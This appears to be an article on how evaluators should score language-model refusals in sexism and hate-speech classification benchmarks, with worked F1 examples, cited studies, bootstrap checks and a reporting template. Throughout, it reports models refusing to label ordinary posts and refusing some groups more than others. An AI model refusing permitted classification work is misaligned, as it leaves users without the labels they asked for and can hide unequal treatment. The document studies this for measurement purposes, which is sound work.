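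| Rule for refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Count as "not sexist" | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.588 | 0.722 | 0.786 |
| Count as "sexist" | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| Count as errors | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.556 | 0.694 | 0.756 |

The most flattering rule depends on the metric. Counting refusals as "sexist" gives the highest F1, while dropping them gives the highest accuracy.

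A milder way to count refusals as errors is to keep "refused" as a third output. A refused post then counts as a miss for its own class but not as a false alarm for the other. This gives an F1 of 0.588 for "sexist" and 0.907 for "not sexist", and a macro F1 of 0.748. By default, the Python library scikit-learn averages macro F1 over every label in the data, so "refused" becomes a third class with an F1 of zero and the macro F1 drops to 0.498. Listing the two real labels explicitly prevents this.

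### The range of possible scores

The evaluator can also work out how much the refusals could matter without choosing a rule. Suppose the model had labelled every post, flagging *a* of the 120 refused sexist posts and *b* of the 30 refused harmless ones. Then

F1 = 2 × (153 + a) / (520 + a + b)

F1 rises with *a* and falls with *b*. It is highest when a = 120 and b = 0, at 546 / 640 = 0.853, and lowest when a = 0 and b = 30, at 306 / 550 = 0.556, the same as counting refusals as errors. Whatever labels the model would have given the refused posts, its F1 would be between these two values. Its accuracy would be between 0.756 and 0.906, a range whose width equals the share of refused posts.

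Narrowing this wide range requires an assumption. A natural one is that the model would have flagged the refused posts at the same rates as the others, 85% of the sexist posts and 10% of the harmless ones. Then *a* is 102, *b* is 3 and F1 is 0.816.

That is clearly above the 0.765 from dropping refusals, even though the model's skill is the same in both calculations. The scores differ because dropping refusals reduced the share of sexist posts from 30% to 21%, and F1 usually falls when positive posts are rarer. Assuming that refused posts are probably typical, as evaluators sometimes do to defend dropping them, leads to a different score when the model refuses sexist and non-sexist posts at different rates.

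### Whether a refusal should count against the model

Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a harmless task as an over-refusal, no matter how harmful the text in it is. A model that refuses to label a post leaves the user without the label they asked for. If refusals didn't lower the score, a model could get a perfect score by labeling ten easy posts correctly and refusing the other 990.

But a refusal is often a less serious failure than a wrong label, because it's visible. Software can send a refused post to a moderator, while a sexist post labelled "not sexist" stays online. If moderators labelled all 150 refused posts correctly, the model and moderators together would reach an F1 of 0.853, the top of the range, but the moderators would have to spend time reading those posts.

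A refusal should lower a model's score as a tool, though not necessarily as much as a wrong label. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the model can't recognise sexism, since a model can apparently represent a request correctly and still refuse it.

When the benchmark stands in for a real system, the scoring rule should match what that system does with an unlabelled post. If a platform leaves up everything the model doesn't flag, counting refusals as "not sexist" is accurate, and 147 of the 300 sexist posts stay online. If the platform hides unlabelled posts, counting refusals as "sexist" is accurate, and it hides 97 harmless posts. The strict error rule is useful mainly as a worst case, because no real system can choose the opposite of a gold label it doesn't have.

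The milder error rule is a reasonable default for a benchmark that isn't designed for a particular platform. It penalises every refusal once. Counting refusals as "not sexist" instead credits the model for the 30 harmless posts it refused to classify, and this credit grows as abuse becomes rarer.

### What remains after dropping refusals

Dropping refusals makes sense when a study is only assessing the quality of the answers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* removed them "to avoid biasing our results". The study measured how AI edits shift the opinions in a text, and a refusal isn't an edit. Llama 3.1 refused under 1% of the tweets, so removing refusals made little difference for that model.

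Sun and colleagues also excluded refusals, since most of their models had very few. They first reran outputs with formatting errors or missing parts, so they wouldn't mistake these for refusals. Other evaluators should copy this step.

Excluding refusals is harder to defend for GPT-5, which refused 261 of the 1,178 posts. Sun and colleagues also tested a method in which the model plays a prosecutor, a defender and a judge who argue over each post, which reduced GPT-5's refusals to 77. GPT-5 alone is therefore scored on 917 posts and the debate version on 1,101, so some of any difference between their scores could come from the 184 extra posts.

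The remaining posts may be easier or harder than the full set. In the detoxification study by Im and colleagues, the refused posts were generally more toxic than average. Openly vicious posts are often the easiest to label, so losing them could make the test harder. However, GPT-5 also refused 44 harmless posts in which the text and image each looked hateful on their own. Those posts are difficult, so losing them makes the test easier. To check the overall effect, researchers can run a trained classifier on all the posts and compare its accuracy on those the chat model refused and those it answered.

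Including refusals in the score without a deliberate rule can also mislead. Kashif and colleagues passed all 154 of Llama 3.1's refusals to seven tools that score text for bias. One tool searches for biased words, which polite refusals rarely contain, so it scored nearly all of them as unbiased. On one set of prompts, its average bias score for responses about North Koreans was 2.16 times the score for responses about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 1.95 times when they were included. Including the refusals made the treatment of the two groups look more equal, even though Llama had refused the North Korean prompts roughly twice as often as the American ones.

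A scoring program will often give a refusal a number even if nobody has decided what that number should mean. A second word list, HurtLex, seemed to pick up the difference in refusals only because one entry, "can", matched the first part of "can't" in every refusal. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18, but was 0.77 without that entry.

### Refusal as a sign of toxicity

The argument for counting refusals as "sexist" or "hateful" is that models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested how well refusals distinguish the two. They had Llama 2 respond 100 times to each of 100 toxic and 100 harmless user prompts, and counted the responses that opened with a refusal phrase. With the best cut-off, the share of refusals separated toxic from harmless prompts with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy was 78% with only one response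 per prompt, a method close to that of an evaluator who treats a single refusal as a positive label.

An accuracy of 78% on a balanced set is far better than chance, but when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the share of refusals detected no toxic prompts. This is probably because Llama 2 refused some harmless prompts every time.

The researchers got much better results by training a simple classifier on the scores the model assigns to every possible first token, using about 5,000 labelled prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset, compared with 5.3% for Meta's Llama Guard filter. Even responses that weren't refusals therefore contained useful information, which an evaluator who only converts refusals into labels doesn't use.

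The strength of the signal depends on the model. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier built on Llama 3 8B caught 28.7% of toxic prompts, while one built on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, caught 9.4%. Compressing Llama 2 7B reduced its figure from 43.9% to 18.2%. Counting refusals as positive could therefore be fairly accurate for one model and badly wrong for another, or for a compressed copy of the same model.

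These labels record whether a user's prompt was toxic, whereas hate-speech benchmark prompts contain a question about a quoted post. One ToxicChat prompt is similar to these. It contains a yes-or-no question about whether two texts named the same people, and one of the texts includes a degrading claim about an academic. The dataset labels the prompt toxic, but the classifier gave it one of the three lowest scores among toxic prompts. This is only one case, but it suggests that the signal may be weak when the request is harmless and only the text is offensive.

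Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) nevertheless scored a hate-speech test this way in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. They asked Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 whether texts from the HateCheck dataset were hateful, and recorded "hateful" when a model's safety training produced a message about hateful or offensive language instead of a "yes" or "no". This is reasonable if the message says that the text itself is hateful, because the model has in effect answered. It's riskier for a bare refusal, because HateCheck deliberately includes harmless sentences with suspicious words, such as one about building a new dyke near a beach. If the word triggered a refusal, the harmless sentence would be recorded as hateful.

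Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, applied the rule to many more refusals. GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 memes. They recorded all 144 as hateful with a confidence of 0.9, assuming that the safety filters respond to content that breaks the rules on hate speech. Their own examples count against this, since the refused memes included a harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio and a caption about India's independence that the dataset labels "not hateful".

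Their results are also hard to interpret. According to the text, the main scores cover only the 343 memes the model answered. The caption of the confusion matrix says it excludes refusals, but its cells add up to 487. If the extra 144 are refusals counted as "hateful", at least 31 of them were wrong, because the matrix shows only 113 hateful memes correctly flagged.

Whether the rule helps a model's score depends on how many of the refused posts are positive. If F is the F1 after dropping refusals, counting them as positive raises it only when

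positive share of refused posts > F / (2 − F)

In the worked example, this threshold is 0.765 / 1.235, or 62%. F1 rises because 80% of the refused posts are sexist. In the study by Sun and colleagues, about 58% of the posts GPT-5 refused were hateful, so the rule would raise GPT-5's F1 only if its F1 on the posts it answered was below 0.74.

The rule can also reward a model that does nothing useful. On a balanced test set, a model that refuses every post would get 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. ScandiBERT, a trained classifier in the Danish study by Adl Zarabi and colleagues, got almost exactly this score by labelling every comment offensive. It was the best of the three trained classifiers on the balanced set.

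### Danish comments and the default label

Adl Zarabi and colleagues, who scored every unreadable output as "not offensive", later went back through the saved outputs to see how often this had happened. The table shows the share of unreadable outputs for some of their eleven prompts, before any fine-tuning:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no question | 3% | 2% | 41% | 13% |
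| Choice between A and B | 1% | 2% | 26% | 1% |
| Sentence to complete | 86% | 98% | 88% | 91% |
| Label, then explanation | 7% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| What the comment does as a speech act | 5% | 3% | 96% | 8% |
| Written definition | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Role of expert moderator | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |

Across all prompts, 21.5% of the outputs scored as "not offensive" were unreadable. This figure includes every kind of unreadable output, not only refusals. Refusals triggered by the comments alone can't explain the pattern of unreadable outputs, because Gemma gave readable answers about the same comments at least 90% of the time with several other prompts.

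The researchers then recalculated macro F1 using only the readable outputs. These are averages over all eleven prompts:

| Model and test set | Unreadable as "not offensive" | Readable only | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, balanced | 0.59 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Gemma, 13% offensive | 0.57 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, balanced | 0.62 | 0.61 | 26% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 | 90% |
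| Fine-tuned Qwen, balanced | 0.63 | 0.68 | 49% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, 13% offensive | 0.45 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, 13% offensive | 0.43 | 0.47 | 71% |

Before fine-tuning, Gemma had almost the same coverage on both test sets, but counting unreadable outputs as "not offensive" lowered its score by seven points on the balanced set and did not lower it on the set where only 13% of comments are offensive. In that set, "not offensive" is usually the right answer, so unreadable outputs have little effect on the score.

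The recalculation also moved fine-tuned Qwen ahead of Gemma on the balanced set and ahead of Mistral on the other set. This doesn't show that Qwen is better, because its score on the balanced set covers only about half of its outputs. The balanced test set is also the smaller one, with 85 comments, and the researchers ran each test once, so differences of a few points could be chance.

Fine-tuned Llama's score barely changed, but that doesn't make it reliable, because it is based on about a quarter of the outputs. This coverage is also hard to reconcile with Llama's published recall, which averages about 69% or more in each balanced test. Half of the comments in the balanced set are offensive, so a model with readable labels for 26% of comments could identify at most 52% of the offensive ones if everything else counted as "not offensive". The original parser may have accepted outputs that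 the later check rejected, or the figures may come from different runs.

### FineMuSe's paired scores

*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) reported two versions of each score from the start. Its dataset, FineMuSe, contains 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts. A model first decides whether a video is sexist. If so, it chooses one or more of four types: stereotypes, denial of inequality, discrimination and objectification. It must answer in JSON, a structured text format.

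For the four types, the main macro F1 covers every video whose gold label is sexist, and unreadable outputs count as choosing no type. The "valid" macro F1 covers only videos that the model labelled sexist and for which it gave a readable list of types. The table shows results on the YouTube videos, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of sexist videos that the model missed in the first step, rounded to the nearest tenth.

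| Model | All sexist videos | "Valid" only | Format errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.6 | 56.8 | 37% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0 | 48.7 | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.1 | 50.6 | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text and images | 64.6 | 79.3 | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text and images | 72.8 | 76.3 | 0% | 10% |

Qwen's "valid" score is 20 points higher than its main score, which moves it from below both Llama models to above them. Much of the gap probably comes from the 37% of outputs that the program couldn't read. These format errors include both refusals and broken JSON, so the gap can't be attributed to safety training.

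Gemini's gap has a different cause. It had essentially no format errors, but it missed about a third of the sexist videos in the first step. The "valid" score excludes these videos, which moves Gemini ahead of Claude. A model can therefore improve its "valid" score by detecting only obvious sexism. To isolate the effect of unreadable outputs, the score would have to include every sexist video with a readable output, even those the model labelled "not sexist".

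The accuracy figures for the first step are also inconsistent. According to the paper, accuracy over all videos counts unreadable outputs as wrong, while "valid" accuracy leaves them out. But for Qwen on the YouTube videos, both are 73.84%, even though 35% of outputs were unreadable. If those outputs counted as wrong, accuracy couldn't be above 65%, so either the 35% figure is wrong or the program didn't apply the stated rule. Evaluators can catch mistakes like this by recalculating one score by hand from the counts of right, wrong and unreadable outputs.

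## Testing whether refusals explain a gap between models

Suppose Model B scores higher than Model A on a sexism benchmark, and A refused some of the posts. B may be better at recognising sexism, or A may only have lost points by refusing. Four tests, run in this order, help an evaluator tell which:

1. Count A's refusals by gold label, severity and target group.
2. Compare the two models on the posts that both answered.
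3. Get labels for the posts A refused with a constrained method, such as structured output.
4. Put a bootstrap interval around each difference between the models.

### Where the refusals fall

The evidence suggests that models don't refuse posts at random, so the posts A answered may not represent the whole benchmark, and dropping the refusals could distort the results. When Im and colleagues asked models to rewrite abusive posts, the refused ones were generally more toxic than average and more often about nationality or religion.

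Statisticians also use a weaker condition, "missing at random", which allows the missing items to differ from the rest as long as facts the evaluator has recorded account for the difference. If A refused more sexist posts than harmless ones, but refused at random within each class, the evaluator could correct the score by reweighting the classes.

Refusals probably fail this condition as well. The missing value is the label A would have given. If A tends to refuse the posts it would have been most likely to flag as hateful, then even among posts with the same gold label, its labels on the answered posts are a poor guide to how it would have labeled the refused ones.

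The easiest check is to count refusals by gold label. Suppose Model A is the model from the scoring example, which refused 120 of 300 sexist posts (40%) and 30 of 700 others (4%). Because these rates are so far apart, Model A's answered-only score is based on a different mix of posts from Model B's score.

To measure severity, the evaluator can use the dataset's own categories or a toxicity classifier, as Im and colleagues did. Severity is worth measuring separately for each model because the general pattern has exceptions. For example, the Davidson tweets that Mistral refused had an average toxicity of 0.839, almost the same as the 0.841 for the whole dataset.

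Refusal rates by target group need more care. A group may have a high rate just because more of the posts about it are hateful. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of toxic and harmless texts:

adjusted rate = (group's refusal rate on toxic texts × toxic share of the benchmark) + (group's refusal rate on harmless texts × harmless share of the benchmark)

For example, say a model refuses 30% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the posts about Muslims are hateful but only 40% of those about women are, the raw refusal rates are 25% and 15%. If the whole benchmark is 60% hateful, adjusting both groups to that share gives a refusal rate of 20% for each, so the gap came entirely from the different mix of hateful and harmless posts.

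In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the correction changed groups' refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. It doesn't affect Llama 3.1 8B's high refusal rate for statements about Jewish people, because that rate covers only harmless texts. The correction only separates toxic texts from harmless ones, so if the hateful posts about one group are more vicious than those about another, some of the difference between the groups' rates will remain.

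A model can also refuse different posts from run to run. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered questions on a sensitive topic in the role of 627 invented people. Over three runs, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of these personas but refused every time for only 17. Refusals were more common for personas who were 15 to 18 years old, very religious or without a high-school education. An evaluator who samples responses should therefore record how often the model refuses each post.

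### Two models that change places

Model B answers all 300 sexist posts. The table splits them by whether A answered, with recall in brackets:

| Sexist posts | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 180 that A answered | 153 (0.85) | 126 (0.70) |
| 120 that A refused | 0 | 102 (0.85) |
| All 300 | 153 (0.51) | 228 (0.76) |

Model B scores higher than model A on the full set when refusals count as misses (0.76 to 0.51), but A scores higher on the shared posts (0.85 to 0.70).

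B's lead of 75 posts comes entirely from the posts A refused, where B caught 102 and A caught none. A caught 27 more than B on the rest. In this sense refusals do explain the gap, and B is the better choice for use without human help if the two raise similar numbers of false alarms.

The 0.51 counts the 120 posts A refused as misses, as the scoring rule requires, and the 0.85 leaves them out, so neither figure measures how well A would have labelled them. If A had answered, its recall on all 300 posts could have been anything from 0.51 to 0.91. It would have matched B by catching 75 of the 120, or 62.5%.

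A might not catch 85% of the sexist posts it refused, even though it caught 85% of the others. It may have refused some posts because they fell near its boundary between "sexist" and "not sexist". If so, its labels for them would be worse than usual. B did better on the posts A refused than on the rest, so they may be easier, but posts that are easy for B aren't necessarily easy for A.

Comparing models only on the posts they all answered introduces another bias, because A's refusals help determine which posts are included. If A refuses the posts it would be most likely to misclassify, its accuracy on the remaining posts will be higher than on the full benchmark. The shared set also shrinks as more models are added. If five models each refuse a different 10% of the posts, only half the benchmark is left, so it's better to compare models two at a time.

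The same comparison is needed for harmless posts. A model that flags every post has a recall of 1.00 on sexist posts, and the table above would not show that it also flags harmless ones.

Zahraei and colleagues' study of cultural knowledge has the same limit. They compared models at several stages of training and found that models refused more sensitive questions at later stages. Accuracy on the sensitive questions that the models answered averaged 0.476 for base models, 0.637 after training on example answers and 0.634 after further training on people's preferences. They take this as a sign that safety training blocks answers without erasing knowledge. They may well be right, but the accuracy figures cover only answered questions, so a model that had lost its knowledge of only the questions it refused could produce the same numbers.

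### Getting labels for the refused posts

To find out how A would have answered the questions it refused, the evaluator has to make it answer them. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a two-pass method for factual questions. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, the evaluator reruns only the refused questions and records whether the answers are right.

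On a sexism benchmark, the second pass would use structured output or label probabilities. It should include the refused harmless posts as well as the sexist ones. Here are three possible results for Model A:

| Flagged among 120 refused sexist posts | Flagged among 30 refused harmless posts | A's recall on all 300 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 3 | 0.83 | A recognises most of what it refuses, and its refusals hid this |
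| 54 | 3 | 0.69 | Refusals explain most of the gap, but B is still ahead |
| 96 | 24 | 0.83 | A flags 80% of both kinds, so the forced labels carry no information |

The first and last rows have the same recall and differ only in their results on the harmless posts. Thirty harmless posts is a small sample. If A flags 3 of them, the true rate at which it flags harmless posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

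It's better to put all the posts through the constrained run for both models, not only the refused ones. Comparing A's forced labels with its free answers, on the posts where it gave them, shows how far the forced labels can be trusted. B's labels may also change under the constraint.

Some labels will change for reasons unrelated to refusal. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave models that judge text and return a fixed label the same item twice with identical instructions and twice with reworded ones, to separate the effect of the wording from each judge's ordinary inconsistency. An evaluator can measure that inconsistency with only one extra run, by repeating the original free-text run. If A changes 3% of its labels on the repeat, a 4% change under structured output is close enough to ignore.

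### Intervals for each difference

A different sample of posts would have given somewhat different scores. A bootstrap estimates how different, using only the posts at hand:

1. Draw 300 posts at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' outputs attached to each post, and compute the difference in recall.
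3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

For the shared posts, each round simply skips those that A refused.

The width of the interval depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose both models catch 111 of the 180 shared posts, only A catches 42, only B catches 15 and neither catches 12. A's lead of 0.15 then has an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.23. On the full set, B's lead of 0.25 has an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.33. Both intervals exclude zero, although the leads are in opposite directions. A larger benchmark would narrow both intervals but wouldn't settle which result matters, because the two results measure different things.

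Variants of the same post need to be drawn together in the bootstrap, because treating near-copies as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Kashif and colleagues similarly resampled prompts, along with all their responses, instead of individual responses.

An interval computed over posts also doesn't show whether a result holds for models outside the test. If three Llama models refuse more than three Qwen models, that is evidence about two companies' training rather than six independent results. In *JudgeSense*, which covers 25 judges from six providers, two of the four main claims failed when Bellibatlu and colleagues treated models from the same provider as related.

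### An audit in which the scores missed the refusals

Besides distorting comparisons between models, uneven refusals can hide how differently one model treats two groups of people, as *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif et al., November 2026) showed. The same measurement mistake carries over to a benchmark of offensive posts, but the paper's refusal rates don't, because it audits bias in free-text responses and doesn't test hate-speech labelling.

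The three models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, had between four and eight billion parameters. One set of 60 prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room or looking after children, involving an American or a North Korean with one of six mental-health descriptions. The other set asked what should be done, for example about housing assistance or a task at work. Each prompt came in two versions, so the three models gave 360 responses per set.

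All the refusals came from Llama:

| Question | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| What should be done | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

The ratio of 1.76 is the one that a missed apostrophe would have reduced to 1.15.

Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, and this difference disappears with them. Scoring the refusals doesn't bring it back. Of the seven instruments in the study, two are word lists, one is a trained toxicity classifier and four are language models acting as judges. This is the share of refusals that each flagged as biased or toxic:

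| Instrument | 63 refusals about feelings | 91 refusals about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100% | 100% |
| HurtLex without the entry "can" | 20.6% | 25.3% |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4.3B as judge | 85.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B as judge | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Mistral as judge | 1.6% | 0% |

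The two Gemma judges flagged nearly everything, including ordinary answers. The Llama and Mistral judges distinguished between responses and rated most refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the gap between the groups look smaller, as it had with Bias-Lexicon. For the prompts about feelings, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

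Each instrument evaluates one response at a time, so even a better judge could not detect unequal refusal rates. A single polite refusal looks the same whether the model refuses one group twice as often as another or treats both alike. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals and, in 10 of them, described the refusal itself as unequal service. But it gave the same reason for refusals about Americans, because it had nothing to compare them with.

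Partial refusals showed the opposite pattern. Among the answers about feelings, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. If the evaluator counted disclaimers as refusals, the two patterns would partly cancel out.

All the refusals come from one compressed model. Prompts about North Koreans may have triggered refusals because of international sanctions rather than bias against the nationality. Only one person checked the refusals by hand, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. These limits do not weaken the main point, which needs only one example of uneven refusals that a score does not reflect.

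Kashif and colleagues propose reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias found in the completed answers. Like that bias measure, an F1 score on a hate-speech benchmark can miss differences in refusal rates between groups. A model that refuses 40% of the posts about Muslims and 5% of those about women can have an excellent F1 on the posts it answers, and only a count of refusals by target group will show the difference.

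### Labels that shift without a refusal

Now suppose that Model A never refuses and instead labels the 150 posts it had refused "not sexist". Its coverage is 100%, so the tests for refusals show no problem. Its recall is still 0.51 and its F1 still 0.588, as when the script counted refusals as "not sexist". Caution that leads to a "not sexist" label therefore affects the score as much as caution that leads to a refusal, and it is harder to detect.

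The clearest early case of over-flagging is the one Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 2 and Mixtral in 2024. They built balanced test sets, removed texts with profanity, and tried five prompts on three models that are now old. Some of the results, as precision / recall:

| Model and prompt | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, choice between A and B | 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.16 |
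| Llama 2 7B, missing word to fill in | 0.60 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.96 |
| Llama 2 7B, yes or no, then explanation | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, yes or no | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

On a balanced set, calling every text hateful gives a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00. Mixtral did this on SBIC. The sensitive groups and topics that trigger this labeling are common in the harmless texts of Latent Hatred and SBIC but not in those of ToxiGen.

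Safety training can't fully explain the gap between the models. With the same prompt, Mixtral caught only 16% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. With no change in its training, Llama 2 over-flagged heavily when it had to fill in a word, but hardly at all when it had to explain its answer.

Models can also lean towards neutral labels. In a study of posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo, GPT-3.5 labelled most posts neutral, but experts who read them closely relabelled many as "pro-Russian". Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, later gave the same posts and prompt to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B, which also labelled most of the posts neutral.

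Rogers and Zhang had previously ranked these models by how often they refused to complete stereotypes about social groups. Llama refused most, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The models ranked in the same order for how often they answered "neutral", and Rogers and Zhang conclude that models with stronger safety training give more neutral labels.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The models labelled posts neutral at similar rates, even though they refused at very different rates. Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes and still called most posts neutral, which suggests that the neutral labels have a cause all four models share.

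Llama's poor reading of Chinese is one possible explanation for the gap. The prompt asked for a short English summary of each post along with its stance. One post was about the capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother. Llama's summary said that Russian forces had captured the mother, and Llama labelled the post neutral. A summary can also leave out the loaded wording that led an expert to call a post pro-Russian. The experts also started from GPT-3.5's labels and corrected them, so those labels may have influenced their judgments.

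*Two Wrongs, No Right* reports errors in both directions. The open-weight model Zephyr labelled 73% of offensive texts as harmless and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of texts in a hate-speech task. Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen all underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion, by 24 to 40 percentage points, and overused the neutral label. None of the four prompt styles tested helped every model.

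Models with more safety training sometimes label hate speech more accurately. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones, giving them political personas. The safety-trained models were 69.0% accurate and the uncensored ones 64.1%. But the models also differed in many other ways, so safety training may not explain the gap.

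### Comparisons that expose a shifted label

Precision and recall, as in the table from Zhang and colleagues, give a first indication. A model whose recall is far above its precision flags too much, but the two scores don't show what triggers the flags. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) splits the harmless comments into those with and without offensive terms and compares how often GPT-4o flagged each kind. Harmless posts can be split the same way by whether they name a group.

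Real posts about different groups also differ in wording, so the cleanest comparison changes only the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each filled in with seven groups, and gave them to four current models from Chinese companies. For each group they computed

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group's sentence − average error on the same sentence about the other six groups)

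Error is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a positive value means the model does worse on this group than on the others with identical wording.

All four models had a high balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences), above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

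The models had to give reasons for their labels, and these reasons also changed with the group named in the sentence. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the sentence hate speech when "trans people" replaced "women". Its reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Hy4 gave wrong labels in these cases instead of refusing, so counting refusals would not reveal them. These errors matter for a sexism benchmark because the model is missing abuse of women, the group the benchmark is about.

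With HateCheck's definition in the prompt and sex listed as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of its reasons referred to immigrants not being on the list.

GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With wording held constant, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences contained slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. The gap in raw rates came largely from differences in the test sentences, so an evaluator who relied on those rates would have overestimated how differently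 the model treats the groups.

Swapping groups shows that a label has shifted, but not whether safety training caused the shift. To test that, the evaluator needs to compare the same model before and after safety training, using the same posts. Both versions also need the same constrained method, because a base model rarely gives a usable answer in free text. Some developers publish intermediate versions, so the evaluator can separate the effects of ordinary instruction training from those of the later rounds that teach caution. If the version without safety training already misses abuse of women or flags harmless posts that mention Muslims, the cause is an earlier stage of training.

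## Reporting refusals and reading results that omit them

Readers can tell whether refusals explain a gap between models only if the evaluator publishes refusal counts. This template is filled in for Model A, the hypothetical model that refused 150 of 1,000 posts.

| Entry | Model A |
|---|---|
| Model and quantisation | Model A 8B Chat, revision 4c1e, 4-bit |
| Where it ran | Local machine, no added filter |
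| Evaluation software | Own script, version 1.2 |
| System prompt | None |
| Output format | Free text, with an instruction to answer only "sexist" or "not sexist" |
| Decoding settings | Greedy, at most 64 tokens, one run |
| Refusal detector and its error | Phrase list, then two readers for every output that wasn't a bare label. The list alone missed 9 of 150 refusals and flagged 4 answers |
| Refusals, all posts | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
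| Refusals by gold label | Sexist: 120 of 300 (40%). Not sexist: 30 of 700 (4%) |
| Refusals by group | Sexist posts that also attack a religion or ethnicity: 35 of 50 (70%). Other sexist posts: 85 of 250 (34%) |
| Partial refusals | 11, all with a readable label |
| Other non-conforming outputs | 0, after a rerun of 6 truncated outputs |
| Coverage | 85% |
| Scoring rule for refusals | A miss for the post's own class, not a false alarm for the other |
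| Full-set score | F1 0.588 (precision 0.695, recall 0.510) |
| Answered-only score | F1 0.765 (precision 0.695, recall 0.850) |
| Bounds | F1 between 0.556 and 0.853, whatever labels the refused posts would have had |

Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. It needs an entry because a compressed copy can behave differently from the original, as happened with the toxicity classifier built on Llama 2.

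Accuracy can depend on the output format as well as the model. MuSeD asked for a one-word answer about 400 Spanish-language videos, and Llama 3 8B and 70B had accuracies of 51.3% and 71.5%. For FineMuSe, De Grazia and colleagues gave the same models the same videos but asked for JSON with a justification, and the accuracies were 61.8% and 83.3%. The prompts may have differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole increase. Still, a reader who compared the 8B model's score from one paper with the 70B model's score from the other would misjudge the gap between the models.

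The template should include coverage because, as Kashif and colleagues argue about bias audits, a reported bias rate has no clear denominator unless the audit gives the refusal rate before filtering.

In the main results of the LALA benchmark of language analysis, Foster and colleagues scored missing outputs as zero. They then recalculated the scores without those outputs for models that often failed to produce text. It would be better to publish both scores for every model, so that readers can compare all the models on the same basis.

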